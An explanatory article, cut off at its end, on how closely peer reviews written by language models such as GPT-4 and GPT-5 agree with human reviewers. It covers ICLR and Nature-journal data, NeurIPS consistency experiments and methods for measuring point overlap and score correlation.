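# How far peer reviews written by language models agree with human reviewers

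## How papers are reviewed, and how a language model writes a review

In peer review, a journal or conference asks researchers in the field to judge a paper before it is published. The reviewers, who are usually anonymous, write reports on the paper's strengths and weaknesses, and an editor or a more senior researcher uses these reports to decide whether to accept it. Since about 2023, researchers have also had large language models (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) write such reports, and have compared them with human reviewers' reports on the same papers.

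People study how far language models' reviews agree with human reviews partly because there are so many papers to review. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report in *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?* that the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main venues for machine-learning research, received 960 submissions in 2018 and 4,966 in 2023. ICLR (2026) counted 19,525 for 2026. The other reason is that some AI systems write research papers on their own and then grade them with a built-in reviewer. The people who build these systems cite the reviewer's agreement with humans as the reason to trust its grades. Human reviewers don't agree with one another very much, and a model's agreement with them has to be judged against that level.

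### One paper at a conference

Computer scientists publish much of their work at conferences with a yearly deadline. ICLR is a convenient example because most of its reviewing is public. Under its author guidelines for 2027, papers were due on 16 September 2026, the main text could run to nine pages, and authors had to leave their names off. Reviewing is double-blind, meaning that authors and reviewers do not know each other's identities. The organisers throw out papers that break these rules, which is called desk rejection.

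Next the paper goes to reviewers, typically three or four. ICML, another large machine-learning conference, assigns four and aims to get at least three good reviews. At ICLR 2026, 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, or about four per paper. ICLR asks each reviewer for a summary, a list of strong and weak points, a recommendation to accept or reject with one or two main reasons, and questions for the authors. Reviewers also give numerical scores, which Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2026 Venue Overview*, an independent tally of the public data, lists as an overall rating, the reviewer's confidence, and separate marks for soundness, presentation and contribution.

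The organisers of ICLR 2027 describe reviewing as a judgement on correctness (is there convincing evidence for the main claims?) and on significance (is the finding new, unexpected and important?). They call correctness mostly objective, though it can take a huge amount of work to verify, and significance entirely subjective. Two competent reviewers can therefore disagree about a paper's significance without either being mistaken.

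ICLR 2027 will release its reviews on 29 October. The authors then have two weeks to reply and upload a revised paper, and reviewers can change their scores in response. After that, the reviewers talk privately with the area chair, the senior person who weighs a paper's reviews and recommends a decision. Authors hear the result on 9 December.

The area chair uses judgment rather than simply averaging the scores. Under ICLR's *Area Chair Guidelines* for 2025, area chairs had to hold an online meeting with the reviewers of every borderline paper, could give less weight to a reviewer who refused to attend, and had to justify their recommendation in a written "meta-review". NeurIPS, another big conference, tells its reviewers that area chairs nearly always follow a unanimous panel. Area chairs have more discretion when the panel is split, as the public scores show. In the 2024 figures from Paper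 Copilot's *ICLR 2026 statistics*, accepted papers had average ratings from 3.6 to 9.0, and rejected papers from 1.0 to 8.0.

ICLR 2026 accepted 5,355 papers and rejected 8,408. Authors withdrew another 5,042. The official acceptance rate of 27.4% counts all submissions, but the rate among papers that stayed in until a decision was 39%. If a study of automated reviewing leaves out withdrawn papers, the acceptance rate in its sample is therefore closer to 39%, unless its authors sampled the papers some other way.

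Unlike conferences, journals have no annual deadline. An editor takes each manuscript as it comes, picks the referees and decides. (ACM FAccT (2025), a computing conference, compares its area chair's job to that of an acting journal editor.) Referees usually write free prose. *Nature Communications* collects no scores and does not ask referees whether it should publish the paper, though they may argue either way (its instructions are reproduced in *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, by Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues, 2026). The authors then revise, and the referees may report again, sometimes over several rounds.

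### Where the data come from

Comparing a model's reviews with human ones requires papers whose human reviews are public, but most venues keep reviews confidential. ICLR runs its reviewing on OpenReview, a website that hosts submissions, reviews and discussion. ICLR keeps the reviews and comments public for both accepted and rejected papers, and withdrawn papers also stay public. Researchers can therefore check whether a model would have rejected the same papers that humans did.

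The other main source is the *Nature* family of journals, several of which publish the referee reports of accepted papers if the authors consent. Liang and colleagues cite a figure of about 46% for authors in *Nature* itself who had consented by 2021. They used 3,096 papers from 15 of these journals and 1,709 from ICLR. Three years later, Fichtl and colleagues used a smaller set from the same two sources. The journals add papers in biology, physics and medicine, which ICLR mostly lacks. But their rejected manuscripts stay private and their reports carry no scores, so these data can show little beyond whether a model raises the same points as the referees.

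According to Fichtl and colleagues, OpenReview does not preserve the PDF that reviewers first saw. If a researcher gives the model a revised version, the authors may already have fixed the problems that reviewers complained about, and the model will seem to have missed them. Fichtl and colleagues avoided this by downloading ICLR 2026 submissions before the revised versions went up, and by finding the original *Nature Communications* manuscripts on Research Square, a site where authors can post a paper when they submit it.

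Midway through the ICLR 2026 discussion period, someone exploited a flaw in OpenReview and released the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs for a large share of the submissions. Reports of threats and collusion followed. ICLR reset every score to its value before the authors' replies and assigned the papers to new area chairs. The human scores for that year therefore reflect only the reviewers' initial judgments, and the new area chairs had to guess how the discussion would have ended when they made their recommendations.

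### Getting a model to write the review

A language-model review is one that the model writes in full from the paper. The term doesn't cover reviews that people write themselves and then tidy up with a chatbot. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* permits this tidying if reviewers disclose it and also submit their own original assessment.

The simplest method is to give the model a single prompt containing both the instructions and the paper. Liang and colleagues extracted the text from each PDF, put their instructions in front of it, and had OpenAI's GPT-4 write four sections in one pass: significance and novelty, reasons for acceptance, reasons for rejection, and suggestions for improvement. GPT-4 could then handle only 8,192 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, including both input and output, so they cut each paper off at 6,500. The average ICLR paper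 fits within that limit, but the average *Nature*-family paper has about 12,400 tokens, so GPT-4 received roughly half of it. GPT-4 also received figure captions but no figures.

Newer models can process a whole paper, including its figures, and prompts have grown accordingly. For *Nature Communications*, Fichtl and colleagues gave each of three models the journal's own referee instructions and asked for one narrative report. For ICLR, they used eleven prompts, one for each field of the review form: summary, soundness mark, presentation mark, contribution mark, strengths, weaknesses, suggestions, ethics, overall score out of ten, the model's confidence in that score, and conduct. Each prompt included the answers to the earlier ones to keep the review consistent.

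Details like these can matter a good deal. Two of the eleven prompts mention NeurIPS, apparently left over from that conference's form, and a model given one conference's description of a good paper may not score like a reviewer at another. Length is a more obvious problem, because a longer review has more chances to include a point the human reviewer made. GPT-5's field-by-field reviews averaged 3,447 words, although the instructions set a maximum of 2,000. That is more than seven times the average of 454 words for ICLR's human reviewers. The gap was narrower for the single-pass journal reports, which averaged 1,306 words against 550 for the human ones.

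Developers can also change the model as well as the prompt. In fine-tuning, they train an existing model further on pairs of papers and reviews until its writing resembles those reviews. Liang and colleagues suggested doing this with a collection of high-quality feedback. The choice of examples would matter, because the model would learn past reviewers' habits along with their judgement.

The most elaborate reviewers are agents, which are models that can open files, run code and search the web before writing a review. In a study of old papers, a model with web search might find the published reviews or the decision, so Fichtl and colleagues switched search off. Developers can also generate several reviews of one paper and combine them. The AI Scientist, a system that writes and grades its own papers, combines five.

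### The AAAI-26 system

While a conference is still reviewing papers, a language model has no published reviews of them to find. In autumn 2025 AAAI, a large general conference on artificial intelligence, added one clearly labelled language-model review to each of the 22,977 papers that entered full review for its 2026 meeting, alongside at least two human reviews. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) describe the system they built for this in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*. It ran on GPT-5, reviewed all the papers in less than a day and cost under a dollar per paper.

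In early tests, GPT-5 misread equations and tables when it had only the PDF of a paper. So a separate program, olmOCR, first converted each paper into structured text, with the mathematics in LaTeX (the notation most mathematicians use to type formulas). GPT-5 then received both the PDF and the text.

GPT-5 then worked through five stages in a fixed order, each with its own prompt and access to the results of all earlier stages. In the story stage, it examined how the paper framed its problem, what gap in earlier work it claimed to fill, and whether the evidence supported that account. In the presentation stage, it assessed clarity and organisation. In the evaluations stage, it checked the datasets, statistics and baselines (the existing methods that a new one has to beat). In the correctness stage, it checked the equations, proofs, algorithms, figures and tables. It could run Python code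 to test calculations in both of these stages. In the significance stage, it could search the web for closely related work to judge novelty and find missing comparisons, but was told to disregard preprints and anything else that had not passed peer review.

GPT-5 then drafted a review in a set layout with a synopsis, strengths, weaknesses and references. It checked the draft against the paper for unsupported claims, factual errors and incomplete citations, and wrote a final version to fix the problems it found.

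As a last check, a smaller model, o4-mini, screened the finished reviews for offensive language, signs of bias, missing sections and anything that revealed the authors' identity, and the team inspected every review it flagged. The model never received the papers, so it could hardly have caught an incorrect criticism.

To test whether the stages helped, Biswas and colleagues had a model plant one error in each of 783 copies of papers from the previous year's conference, and had a model judge whether a review caught the error. A single prompt with no stages caught 43% of the errors, and the full system caught 64%. The finished review left out some errors that a stage had found. The significance stage caught 53% of the errors concerning significance, but the finished review caught only 45%.

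The AAAI-26 system gave no scores or recommendations. Its reviews were meant as extra input and did not replace any human reviewer, and more survey respondents found them useful than not. The pilot was large, but without scores it cannot show whether GPT-5 would have rated the papers as the humans did. Comparing the reviews with the final decisions would not help much either, because the area chairs could read the AI review before deciding.

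### What "agreement" can mean

Researchers who report that a model agrees with human reviewers may have measured different things. Some compare review points, each of which is one criticism of one aspect of the paper. Overlap is the extent to which two reviews raise the same points. Coverage measures overlap in one direction, as the share of one reviewer's points that another reviewer also raises.

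Other researchers compare scores. They can check whether the model ranks papers in the same order as human reviewers do, or whether its scores are close to theirs. A model that scores every paper two points higher than the humans do still ranks the papers in the same order.

Finally, decision agreement is how often the model's accept or reject decision matches the venue's. This measure can overstate how good a reviewer is. Someone who rejected every paper at ICLR 2026 without reading it would have matched 61% of the accept-or-reject decisions.

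Suppose two reviewers read a paper that proposes a faster way to train image classifiers. Reviewer A makes three criticisms: the experiments use only two datasets, they leave out the strongest competing method, and they don't test which part of the new method makes training faster. A thinks all this is fixable, gives the paper 6 out of 10 and recommends acceptance. Reviewer B makes the same three criticisms and adds a fourth, about a confusing diagram. But B suspects that the missing competitor would have done better, gives the paper 3 and recommends rejection. The reviewers agree almost completely on the paper's flaws but differ widely in their scores and make opposite recommendations.

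Reviewer C gives the paper 6, recommends acceptance, and has only one complaint, a faulty proof in the appendix. If A is a human and C is a model, researchers who compare scores or decisions will find a perfect match on this paper, while those who measure overlap between complaints will find none.

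## How much human reviewers agree with one another

There is no set of correct decisions to check peer reviews against, but researchers can send the same papers through the process twice and compare the results. The organisers of NeurIPS did this in 2014 and 2021, each time giving about a tenth of the submissions to two committees that worked separately.

### Two committees for the same paper

Cortes and Lawrence (2021) ran the 2014 experiment as the conference's programme chairs and describe it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*. They picked about 170 of the 1,678 submissions at random for two committees to review. They split the reviewers between the committees at random, but divided the area chairs by hand so that both committees had the right expertise. Each committee assigned an area chair and at least three reviewers to each of the selected papers, and the authors replied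 to each committee separately. Area chairs knew which papers were in the experiment, but reviewers did not.

Of the 166 papers that completed the process, both committees accepted 22 and both rejected 101. They disagreed on the other 43, or 25.9%. Cortes had forecast 25% and Lawrence 20%.

Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report the larger 2021 experiment in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*. This time the organisers told neither the reviewers nor the area chairs about the duplicates. They analysed the 882 duplicated papers that were still under review when authors received their first reviews:

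| | Second committee accepted | Second committee did not accept |
|---|---|---|
| First committee accepted | 99 | 107 |
| First committee did not accept | 96 | 580 |

The committees disagreed on 203 papers (107 plus 96), which is 23.0% of the total.

A more alarming figure from the same experiments is that about half of the accepted papers would change if the conference ran its reviewing again. Both figures come from the same 203 disagreements, divided by different totals. The first committee accepted 206 papers and the second accepted 195, which makes 401 acceptances. In 203 of these, or 50.6%, the other committee rejected the paper. The remaining 198 are the 99 papers that both committees accepted, each counted twice. The 23% is lower because its total includes the 580 papers that neither committee accepted. If the committees accept a share *a* of papers on average and disagree on a share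 *d*, the share of acceptances that the other committee rejects is *d*/(2*a*).

In 2014 the corresponding share was 43 of 87 acceptances, or 49%. Cortes and Lawrence warn that this figure rests on few papers, and estimate that a second committee would confirm between 38% and 64% of acceptances. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026), an independent researcher's reanalysis of both experiments, gives a narrower range of 43% to 55% from the 2021 sample.

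Two committees choosing at random would also agree on many papers, because both would reject most of them. In 2021 the average acceptance rate was 22.7%. At that rate, random committees would disagree on 35.1% of papers (2 × 0.227 × 0.773), and each would reject 77% of the papers the other accepted. The real committees disagreed on 23.0% of papers, and each rejected 51% of the papers the other accepted, which is about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. The 2014 result was similar, with 25.9% disagreement compared with 37.5% at random.

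The 580 papers in the bottom right of the table include 118 that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews. The table counts these as agreement, although neither committee decided on them. Huang leaves them out and finds that the committees disagreed on 203 of the remaining 764 papers (26.6%) and agreed on 73.4%. Rejecting every paper unread would have matched slightly more of the committees' decisions, 73.8%.

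Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by averaging accuracy on accepted papers with accuracy on rejected papers. If one committee's decisions are treated as correct, the other gets 49% of the acceptances and 82% of the rejections right, for a balanced accuracy of 66%. The reader who rejects everything scores 50%. The AI Scientist later used the 66% as a human benchmark for its reviewer.

Many of the disagreements were over borderline papers. Area chairs had to note whether they would mind if their decision moved up or down a step. Disagreement falls from 23.0% to 16.0% if a rejection that could move up counts as agreeing with a plain acceptance, and an acceptance that could move down counts as agreeing with a rejection. Other cases were not close, including 24 papers on which each committee was unanimous but the two committees reached opposite decisions.

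The two committees agreed even less about which papers were outstanding. One chose 29 papers for talks or other special attention and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Random choice would have produced a similarly small overlap. Beygelzimer and colleagues conclude that a more selective conference would make more arbitrary decisions.

In the 2021 experiment, some authors put more effort into answering the committee that gave their paper the higher average score, and for 50 papers they replied only to that committee. This could have made the two committees disagree more, but NeurIPS accepted only two of the 50 papers, so it can't explain much of the disagreement.

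No one has run this experiment at ICLR, where most studies of language-model reviews get their papers. Huang estimated the result from public scores and decisions from 2017 to 2025. He fitted a statistical model of how much reviewers' scores vary around each paper's quality, simulated two committees per paper, and found that they would disagree on 20–25% of decisions. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because when Huang tested the method on NeurIPS 2021, assuming four reviewers per committee, it gave 21.9%, while the experiment had found 26.6%. Allowing for some randomness in the area chair's decision raised that estimate to 25.7%.

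### From committees to single reviewers

These results are all for committee decisions, which combine several reviews, the authors' replies, a discussion and an area chair's judgment. Such decisions should be more stable than one reviewer's opinion. A language model that writes one review is more like a single reviewer, so it should be compared against a different baseline.

One way to estimate how much reviewers agree is to work backwards from the committees' scores. In 2014, the two committees' average scores had a correlation of 0.55. (A correlation of 1 means the scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they have no linear relation.) In 2021, the correlation was 0.575 for the initial scores and 0.586 for the final ones, so discussion within each committee barely brought their scores closer together.

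Averages are less noisy than single scores, and the Spearman-Brown formula converts the correlation between two averages into the correlation between two individuals. Beygelzimer and colleagues do not state how many reviewers each committee had, but Huang found that NeurIPS papers from that year typically had four public reviews. Four reviewers per committee would imply a correlation of about 0.26 between two single reviewers, and three would imply 0.32. The same calculation for 2014, with three reviewers, gives 0.29.

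Cortes and Lawrence had a more optimistic estimate. They divided each score into the paper's quality as all reviewers see it, the reviewer's general harshness or leniency, and the reviewer's personal opinion of the paper. After they removed harshness, shared quality and personal opinion each accounted for about half of the variation in scores. That split implies a correlation of 0.50 between two individual reviewers, and about 0.75 between the averages of two groups of three. The correlation between committees was well below that, at 0.55, although Cortes and Lawrence treat it as consistent with their estimate.

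The gap could arise because reviewers influence one another. Huang points out that reviewers on the same ICLR paper can read each other's reviews before finalizing their scores, and cites Kargaran and colleagues, who found that disagreement fell by 9–10% after authors replied. Some of this convergence then appears in a statistical model as if it were a shared view of the paper's quality. The two NeurIPS committees had no contact, so their scores better measure how far two people agree independently.

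Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured agreement between single reviewers more directly in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*. They collected reviews of 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences from 2017 to 2025 and paired papers from the same conference. When one reviewer's score put the first paper above the second, another reviewer's score did the same in 61.0% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

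The "reviewer" in this comparison is a position on the list, such as the first reviewer of each paper, and different people usually fill it for the two papers. A harsh reviewer of one paper and a lenient reviewer of the other can therefore reverse the order. For this reason, Bao and colleagues say that 61.0% should be below the agreement two people would reach if both read both papers. The sample also includes conferences like NeurIPS that by default publish reviews only for accepted papers, and papers of similar quality are harder to put in order. On the other hand, Bao and colleagues left out ties, which removes some of the hardest comparisons.

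If scores follow a bell curve, agreement on 61% of pairs corresponds to a correlation of about 0.34. That is close to the 0.26–0.32 from the NeurIPS committees, even though the data and method are different. For machine-learning conferences, a reasonable working figure is a correlation of about 0.3 between two reviewers who have not talked to each other.

### Why an average is easier to match

Noise in human scores limits how well anyone can agree with them. Suppose a judge knows exactly how good each paper is by the standards that reviewers share. If two ordinary reviewers correlate at 0.3, this judge would correlate with either of them at only about 0.55, the square root of 0.3. The rest of each reviewer's score reflects personal opinion, which the judge cannot predict. A model that correlates with individual reviewers at 0.4 may therefore be doing well.

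Researchers often compare a model with the average score of a paper's reviewers instead of with one reviewer. Averaging cancels out some of the reviewers' personal opinion, so the model's correlation goes up even though the model is no better. To compare the model fairly with a human, researchers have to measure how well another human matches the same average.

Suppose that all reviewers' scores have the same spread, which we can set to a variance of 1, and that any two reviewers correlate at *r*. Take one reviewer and the average of *k* others. The covariance between them (how much they vary together, before adjusting for spread) is simply *r*, since the reviewer has that covariance with every member of the group. The variance of the average is (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k*, which shrinks as *k* grows. Dividing the covariance by the square root of that variance gives the expected correlation:

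*r* × √*k* / √(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

The table applies this to three values of *r*. Its last column gives the score of the perfect judge described above.

| Correlation between two reviewers | One reviewer against the average of three others | One reviewer against the average of four others | Perfect judge against the average of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.63 |
| 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.79 |
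| 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.85 |

The first row comes from *The AI Scientist*, in which Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested their automated reviewer on 500 papers from ICLR 2022. They found a correlation of 0.14 between the scores of two human reviewers of the same paper, and 0.18 between the model's score and the average human score. They concluded that the model agrees with the average reviewer better than two individual reviewers agree with each other.

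The model's correlation of 0.18 is higher than the 0.14 between two humans, but it measures agreement with the average of several reviewers, not with one. If two humans correlate at 0.14, another human would be expected to correlate at 0.21 with the average of three reviewers and at 0.23 with the average of four. ICLR papers had 3.9 reviews on average that year, by Huang's counts, so 0.23 is the more relevant figure, and the model's 0.18 is below it. By the same calculation, a model that correlates at 0.18 with the average would correlate at only about 0.11 or 0.12 with a single reviewer, compared with 0.14 for a second human.

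With 500 papers, each of these correlations has a margin of error of roughly 0.09 either way. That is larger than the gaps between 0.18 and 0.23 and between 0.14 and 0.18, so the data are not enough to tell whether the model was better or worse than a human.

The correction also assumes that all reviewers have the same spread of scores and the same agreement with colleagues (*r*), although real reviewers differ in both. Another assumption is that the extra human agrees with the panel as well as its members agree with each other. If the panel has already discussed the paper, a newcomer who, like a language model, missed the discussion would probably agree less, and the formula would set the benchmark too high.

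A bigger problem is that the 0.14 itself is surprisingly low. *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* (2025) makes the like-for-like comparison that Lu and colleagues lacked, comparing one review's score with the average of the others for papers with at least three reviews. The correlation was 0.50 across its ICLR papers and 0.48 across a broader set from OpenReview. A correlation of 0.50 with the average implies a correlation of about 0.4 between two single reviewers. Huang's estimates for ICLR are also around 0.4 or above in most years, and 0.47 in 2022, the year Lu and colleagues sampled.

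Some of that agreement probably comes from discussion. Still, the more cautious 0.3 from the NeurIPS committees is about twice 0.14, and the difference is larger than the 0.09 margin of error. It is unclear why Lu and colleagues found so little agreement. If the usual figures hold for their papers, a human's agreement with the average would have been between 0.4 and 0.55, far above the model's 0.18. Any claim that a model agrees with humans as well as they agree with each other therefore needs a human figure from the same papers, and it is worth checking that figure against others.

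### What the disagreement means

Low agreement could mean that reviewers are careless, that they value different things, or that each one notices something the others missed. At NeurIPS 2021, two committees disagreed on 203 papers. Beygelzimer and colleagues later showed area chairs and their supervisors the other committee's reviews of these papers, and got responses about 99 of them. In 48% of the responses, respondents described the paper as borderline and saw no real disagreement. In 45% they stood by the original decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee was right.

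Some chairs described real disagreements about how much a contribution was worth or how serious a limitation was. In other cases, one committee had found a significant problem that the other had missed, such as a faulty proof or very similar earlier work. These last disagreements are not ordinary noise, because if a proof is wrong, the committee that noticed is right, and a reviewer who agreed with the other committee would share its mistake.

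People who know the papers very well also disagree, so carelessness can't be the whole explanation either. In a survey that Beygelzimer and colleagues ran alongside the experiment, authors ranked their own submissions by scientific contribution. Pairs of co-authors disagreed on the ranking of their joint papers roughly a third of the time.

More agreement would not necessarily make reviewing better. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that accept papers based on their number of references, which would make their decisions perfectly consistent but worthless. They add that if reviewers are going to make mistakes anyway, it may be better for those mistakes to differ, since a shared mistake could exclude the same kind of paper every time. This matters for language models because one model can review every paper at a conference. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *APRES*,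 repeated the design of the NeurIPS experiments with language models to show that their reviewing system was reliable, but a system that makes the same mistake twice can also pass such a test.

Human scores also don't reliably predict which papers turn out to matter. Cortes and Lawrence looked up the 2014 papers seven years later and found no significant correlation between reviewers' scores and citations among accepted papers (0.05). Among the rejected papers they could trace, the correlation was 0.22, so reviewers seem to have been somewhat better at recognising weak papers than at ranking good ones. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Citations are a crude measure of a paper's worth, as Cortes and Lawrence acknowledge, and reviewers were scoring quality rather than predicting influence.

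A model could reach the human level of agreement, a correlation of about 0.3 with a single reviewer, without judging papers the way humans do. Two experts' scores might correlate at 0.3 because they share a rough sense of quality but each catches flaws that the other misses. A model might reach the same correlation by giving polished writing higher scores, if better papers also tend to be better written.

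## How often models and humans raise the same points

Many researchers compare the criticisms in reviews rather than the scores. In 2023, Liang and colleagues developed a way to do this for thousands of papers, and later researchers have kept its basic steps. The resulting percentages range from about 3% to 83%, largely because researchers count different things.

### Splitting, matching and counting

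To compare reviews, researchers first split each one into points. If a reviewer writes that the authors tested their method on only two small datasets and never stated the learning rate, that sentence contains two points, because the authors could fix either problem without fixing the other. Liang and colleagues had GPT-4 turn each human and GPT-4 review into a numbered list of criticisms, leaving out praise. Fichtl and colleagues later found a good reason to leave it out, when a single broad compliment from one of their models matched six separate compliments from human reviewers.

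The second step is to find the points that two lists share. Matching exact words doesn't work well, because another reviewer might make the complaint about datasets by calling the evaluation too narrow. Liang and colleagues therefore gave GPT-4 both lists and asked it which points matched in meaning. A language model in this role is called a model judge. GPT-4 matched points too readily, so they also had it rate the similarity of each pair from 5 to 10 and kept only pairs rated 7 or higher.

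The last step is to count. If *A* is the set of points in one review and *B* is the set in another, Liang and colleagues' main measure, the hit rate, is:

|*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A*|

The overlap between two reviews is the share of points in the first that also appear in the second, so it depends on which review comes first. If a model makes ten points, a human makes four, and they have two in common, the human raised 20% of the model's points and the model raised 50% of the human's.

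Liang and colleagues checked by hand how well GPT-4 split reviews into points and matched those points. Of the points GPT-4 listed, 97.7% were genuine, and it found 96.0% of the points in the reviews. It was less accurate at matching. Three co-authors judged 12,035 pairs of points without seeing GPT-4's answers. GPT-4 found 87.8% of their matches, but only 77.7% of the matches it reported were correct. It therefore reported about 13% more matches than they did, so the overlap figures are probably a little too high. Humans also sometimes disagreed about what counts as the same point, and two annotators gave the same answer on 89.8% of a sample of 800 pairs.

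### GPT-4 and human reviewers in 2023

These are the main results for the *Nature*-family and ICLR papers:

| | *Nature* family | ICLR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's points that a given human also raised | 30.85% | 39.23% |
| One human's points that another human also raised | 28.58% | 35.25% |
| GPT-4's points that at least one human raised | 57.55% | 77.18% |

To make the first two rows comparable, Liang and colleagues shortened the human reviews. If GPT-4 made six points about a paper, they checked only the first six points of one human's review against another's. The results were similar without this step. The overlap almost disappeared when they compared GPT-4's reviews with human reviews of other papers, so generic complaints can't explain much of the overlap.

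On this measure, GPT-4 agreed with a human about as well as another human did. Agreement also depended heavily on the paper. At ICLR, the best accepted papers get a talk (an "oral") and the next best a "spotlight":

| ICLR decision | GPT-4 and one human | Two humans |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted as oral | 30.63% | 23.54% |
| Accepted as spotlight | 32.12% | 24.52% |
| Rejected | 47.09% | 43.80% |

The abstract of the 2023 preprint gives GPT-4's overlap on rejected papers as 43.80%, while the results section gives 47.09%. The abstract probably uses the figure for the overlap between two human reviewers, which is also 43.80%.

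Liang and colleagues suggest that rejected papers have more obvious flaws, which any reviewer is likely to notice. This may also explain why overlap looks lower at journals than at ICLR, since all the journal papers had been accepted. GPT-4's average overlap on them (30.85%) is almost the same as on ICLR's orals and spotlights. Its overlap ranged from 15.58% at *Communications Materials* to 39.16% at *Nature*, and overlap between two humans varied across journals in much the same way.

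GPT-4 was more likely to raise a point if several humans had raised it. For the *Nature*-family papers, it raised 11.39% of the points that came from one reviewer, 20.67% of those that came from two, and 31.67% of those that came from three or more. The ICLR figures were 15.39%, 26.21% and 39.33%. Liang and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 can identify the major problems. That may be right, but the pattern could also come from the way points were matched. If two reviewers make the same point in different words, the model judge may have two chances to find a match. With an independent 11.39% chance for each wording, points from two reviewers would match 21.5% of the time and points from three would match 30.4%, which is close to the *Nature*-family results.

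The order of the points is somewhat better evidence, if reviewers tend to put their main concerns first. GPT-4 raised 21.23% of the points in the first quarter of each journal review and 16.74% of those in the second, and the share kept falling in the later quarters.

These last figures are all well below 30.85% because they measure the share of the humans' points that GPT-4 raised, while 30.85% is the share of GPT-4's points that a human raised. GPT-4 did less well by this measure, missing more than two-thirds of even the points that three or more journal referees had made. It was at a disadvantage, though, because it received only part of a typical journal paper.

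### Three agents and 82 journal papers

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, tested newer models more fairly. They chose 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, 73 of them from *Nature Communications*. The set included 38 papers in the physical sciences, 30 in the biological sciences and 14 in the health sciences. Each had public referee reports and its original manuscript on Research Square.

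The AI reviewers were agents running on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. They could open the manuscript, figures, supplementary files and the authors' code, run programs, and search the web, except for the publisher's sites. Kim and colleagues asked each agent for at most five points, starting with the most serious, and told it to support each one with quotations. For the human reviews, they used only the first round of reports and at most three referees per paper, and split the reports into points by hand. The agents averaged 4.2 points per paper, and the human reviews averaged 8.8. Kim and colleagues recruited 45 scientists to rate every point for correctness, importance and evidence.

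Liang and colleagues treated a pair of points as either a match or not a match. Kim and colleagues used four grades:

1. The points concern different parts of the paper.
2. They concern the same part but make different criticisms.
3. They make the same criticism of the same part but cite different evidence.
4. They make the same criticism of the same part with the same evidence.

For example, if one reviewer says that Figure 2 lacks error bars and another says that colour-blind readers can't make out its colours, the pair gets the second grade. If both complain about the error bars but quote different sentences from the methods section, it gets the third. Kim and colleagues count the third and fourth grades as the same criticism. This table gives the share of a human reviewer's points that other reviewers covered:

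| Compared with | Same part of the paper | Same criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Another human | 43.8% | 25.8% |
| One AI reviewer | 64.2% | 27.1% |
| Three AI reviewers together | 83.0% | 46.3% |

One AI reviewer covered about as many of a human's criticisms as another human did. The difference of 1.3 percentage points is far too small to be meaningful in a sample of 82 papers. More surprisingly, the AI reviewers matched the humans while making half as many points. Part of the reason must be that they were told to list only serious problems, while the human reports also contain small remarks that nobody else is likely to make. When Kim and colleagues counted only the human points that the scientists had rated correct, significant and well supported, coverage rose to 36.3% for one AI reviewer and 59.2% for three.

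The agents were much better at finding the places that human reviewers criticized than at making the same criticisms. Three of the agents together commented on 83.0% of the places where a human had found fault, but they often found a different fault there. The format of their reviews may have raised this percentage, because each AI point came with several quotations, often from different parts of the submission, and so had more chances to overlap with a human's point.

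Of the AI reviewers' points, 74.0% had a counterpart in at least one human review and 26.0% had none. The margin of error for the unmatched share is wide, from about 16% to 35%. The scientists rated most of the unmatched points as correct.

### Correcting the judge's mistakes

Comparing every point with every point from the other reviewers of the same paper produced 65,704 pairs, too many to check by hand. Kim and colleagues therefore used GPT-5.4 as the judge and tested it on 164 pairs they had labelled themselves. It identified 87.1% of the real matches (sensitivity) and rejected 96.8% of the pairs that did not match (specificity).

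Even a judge this accurate reports many false matches, because nearly all pairs of points do not match. If 34 of 1,000 pairs of points from two human reviewers really match, the judge finds about 30 of them. It also wrongly accepts 3.2% of the other 966, which is 31 pairs. It therefore reports 61 matches, or 6.1% instead of 3.4%, and about half of them are false.

Since Kim and colleagues knew roughly how often the judge made each kind of mistake, they could work backwards. The share of pairs that the judge reports as matches is the real matches it finds plus the false alarms:

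observed = true × sensitivity + (1 − true) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true share gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

true = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the judge marks 8% of pairs as matches, the estimate is (0.08 + 0.968 − 1) / (0.871 + 0.968 − 1) = 0.048 / 0.839, or about 5.7%.

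The correction has a large effect when matches are rare but little effect when they are common, because missed matches and false alarms almost cancel out at a true rate of about 21%. It also depends on a small test set. The published rates are consistent with the judge having wrongly accepted three of 94 non-matching pairs. With two or four such errors, the 3.4% rate for human reviewers would have been about 4.6% or 2.2%, respectively. Kim and colleagues include this uncertainty in their margins of error, which is partly why the margins are so wide. The correction also assumes that the judge makes mistakes as often on the full set of pairs as it did on the 164 test pairs.

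### Longer reviews cover more

Kim and colleagues limited the AI reviewers to five points, whereas Fichtl and colleagues let theirs write at length and got what looks like a much better result. They had GPT-5 and two models with publicly available weights, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-VL, review 50 papers from ICLR 2026 and 31 from *Nature Communications*. For each paper, they pooled the weaknesses listed by all the human reviewers and measured how many of these a model's review also contained. For comparison, they held out one human reviewer at a time and measured how much of the others' criticism that person covered. GPT-5.5 judged whether two criticisms concerned the same thing, and could read the paper to decide.

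At ICLR, GPT-5 covered 52% of the weaknesses human reviewers raised, while a human reviewer covered 27%. At *Nature Communications* the figures were 33% and 14%, so GPT-5 covered about twice as much as a human in both places. The drop from ICLR to the journal fits what Liang and colleagues found about rejected papers, because 29 of the 50 ICLR papers were rejected and all the journal papers were accepted.

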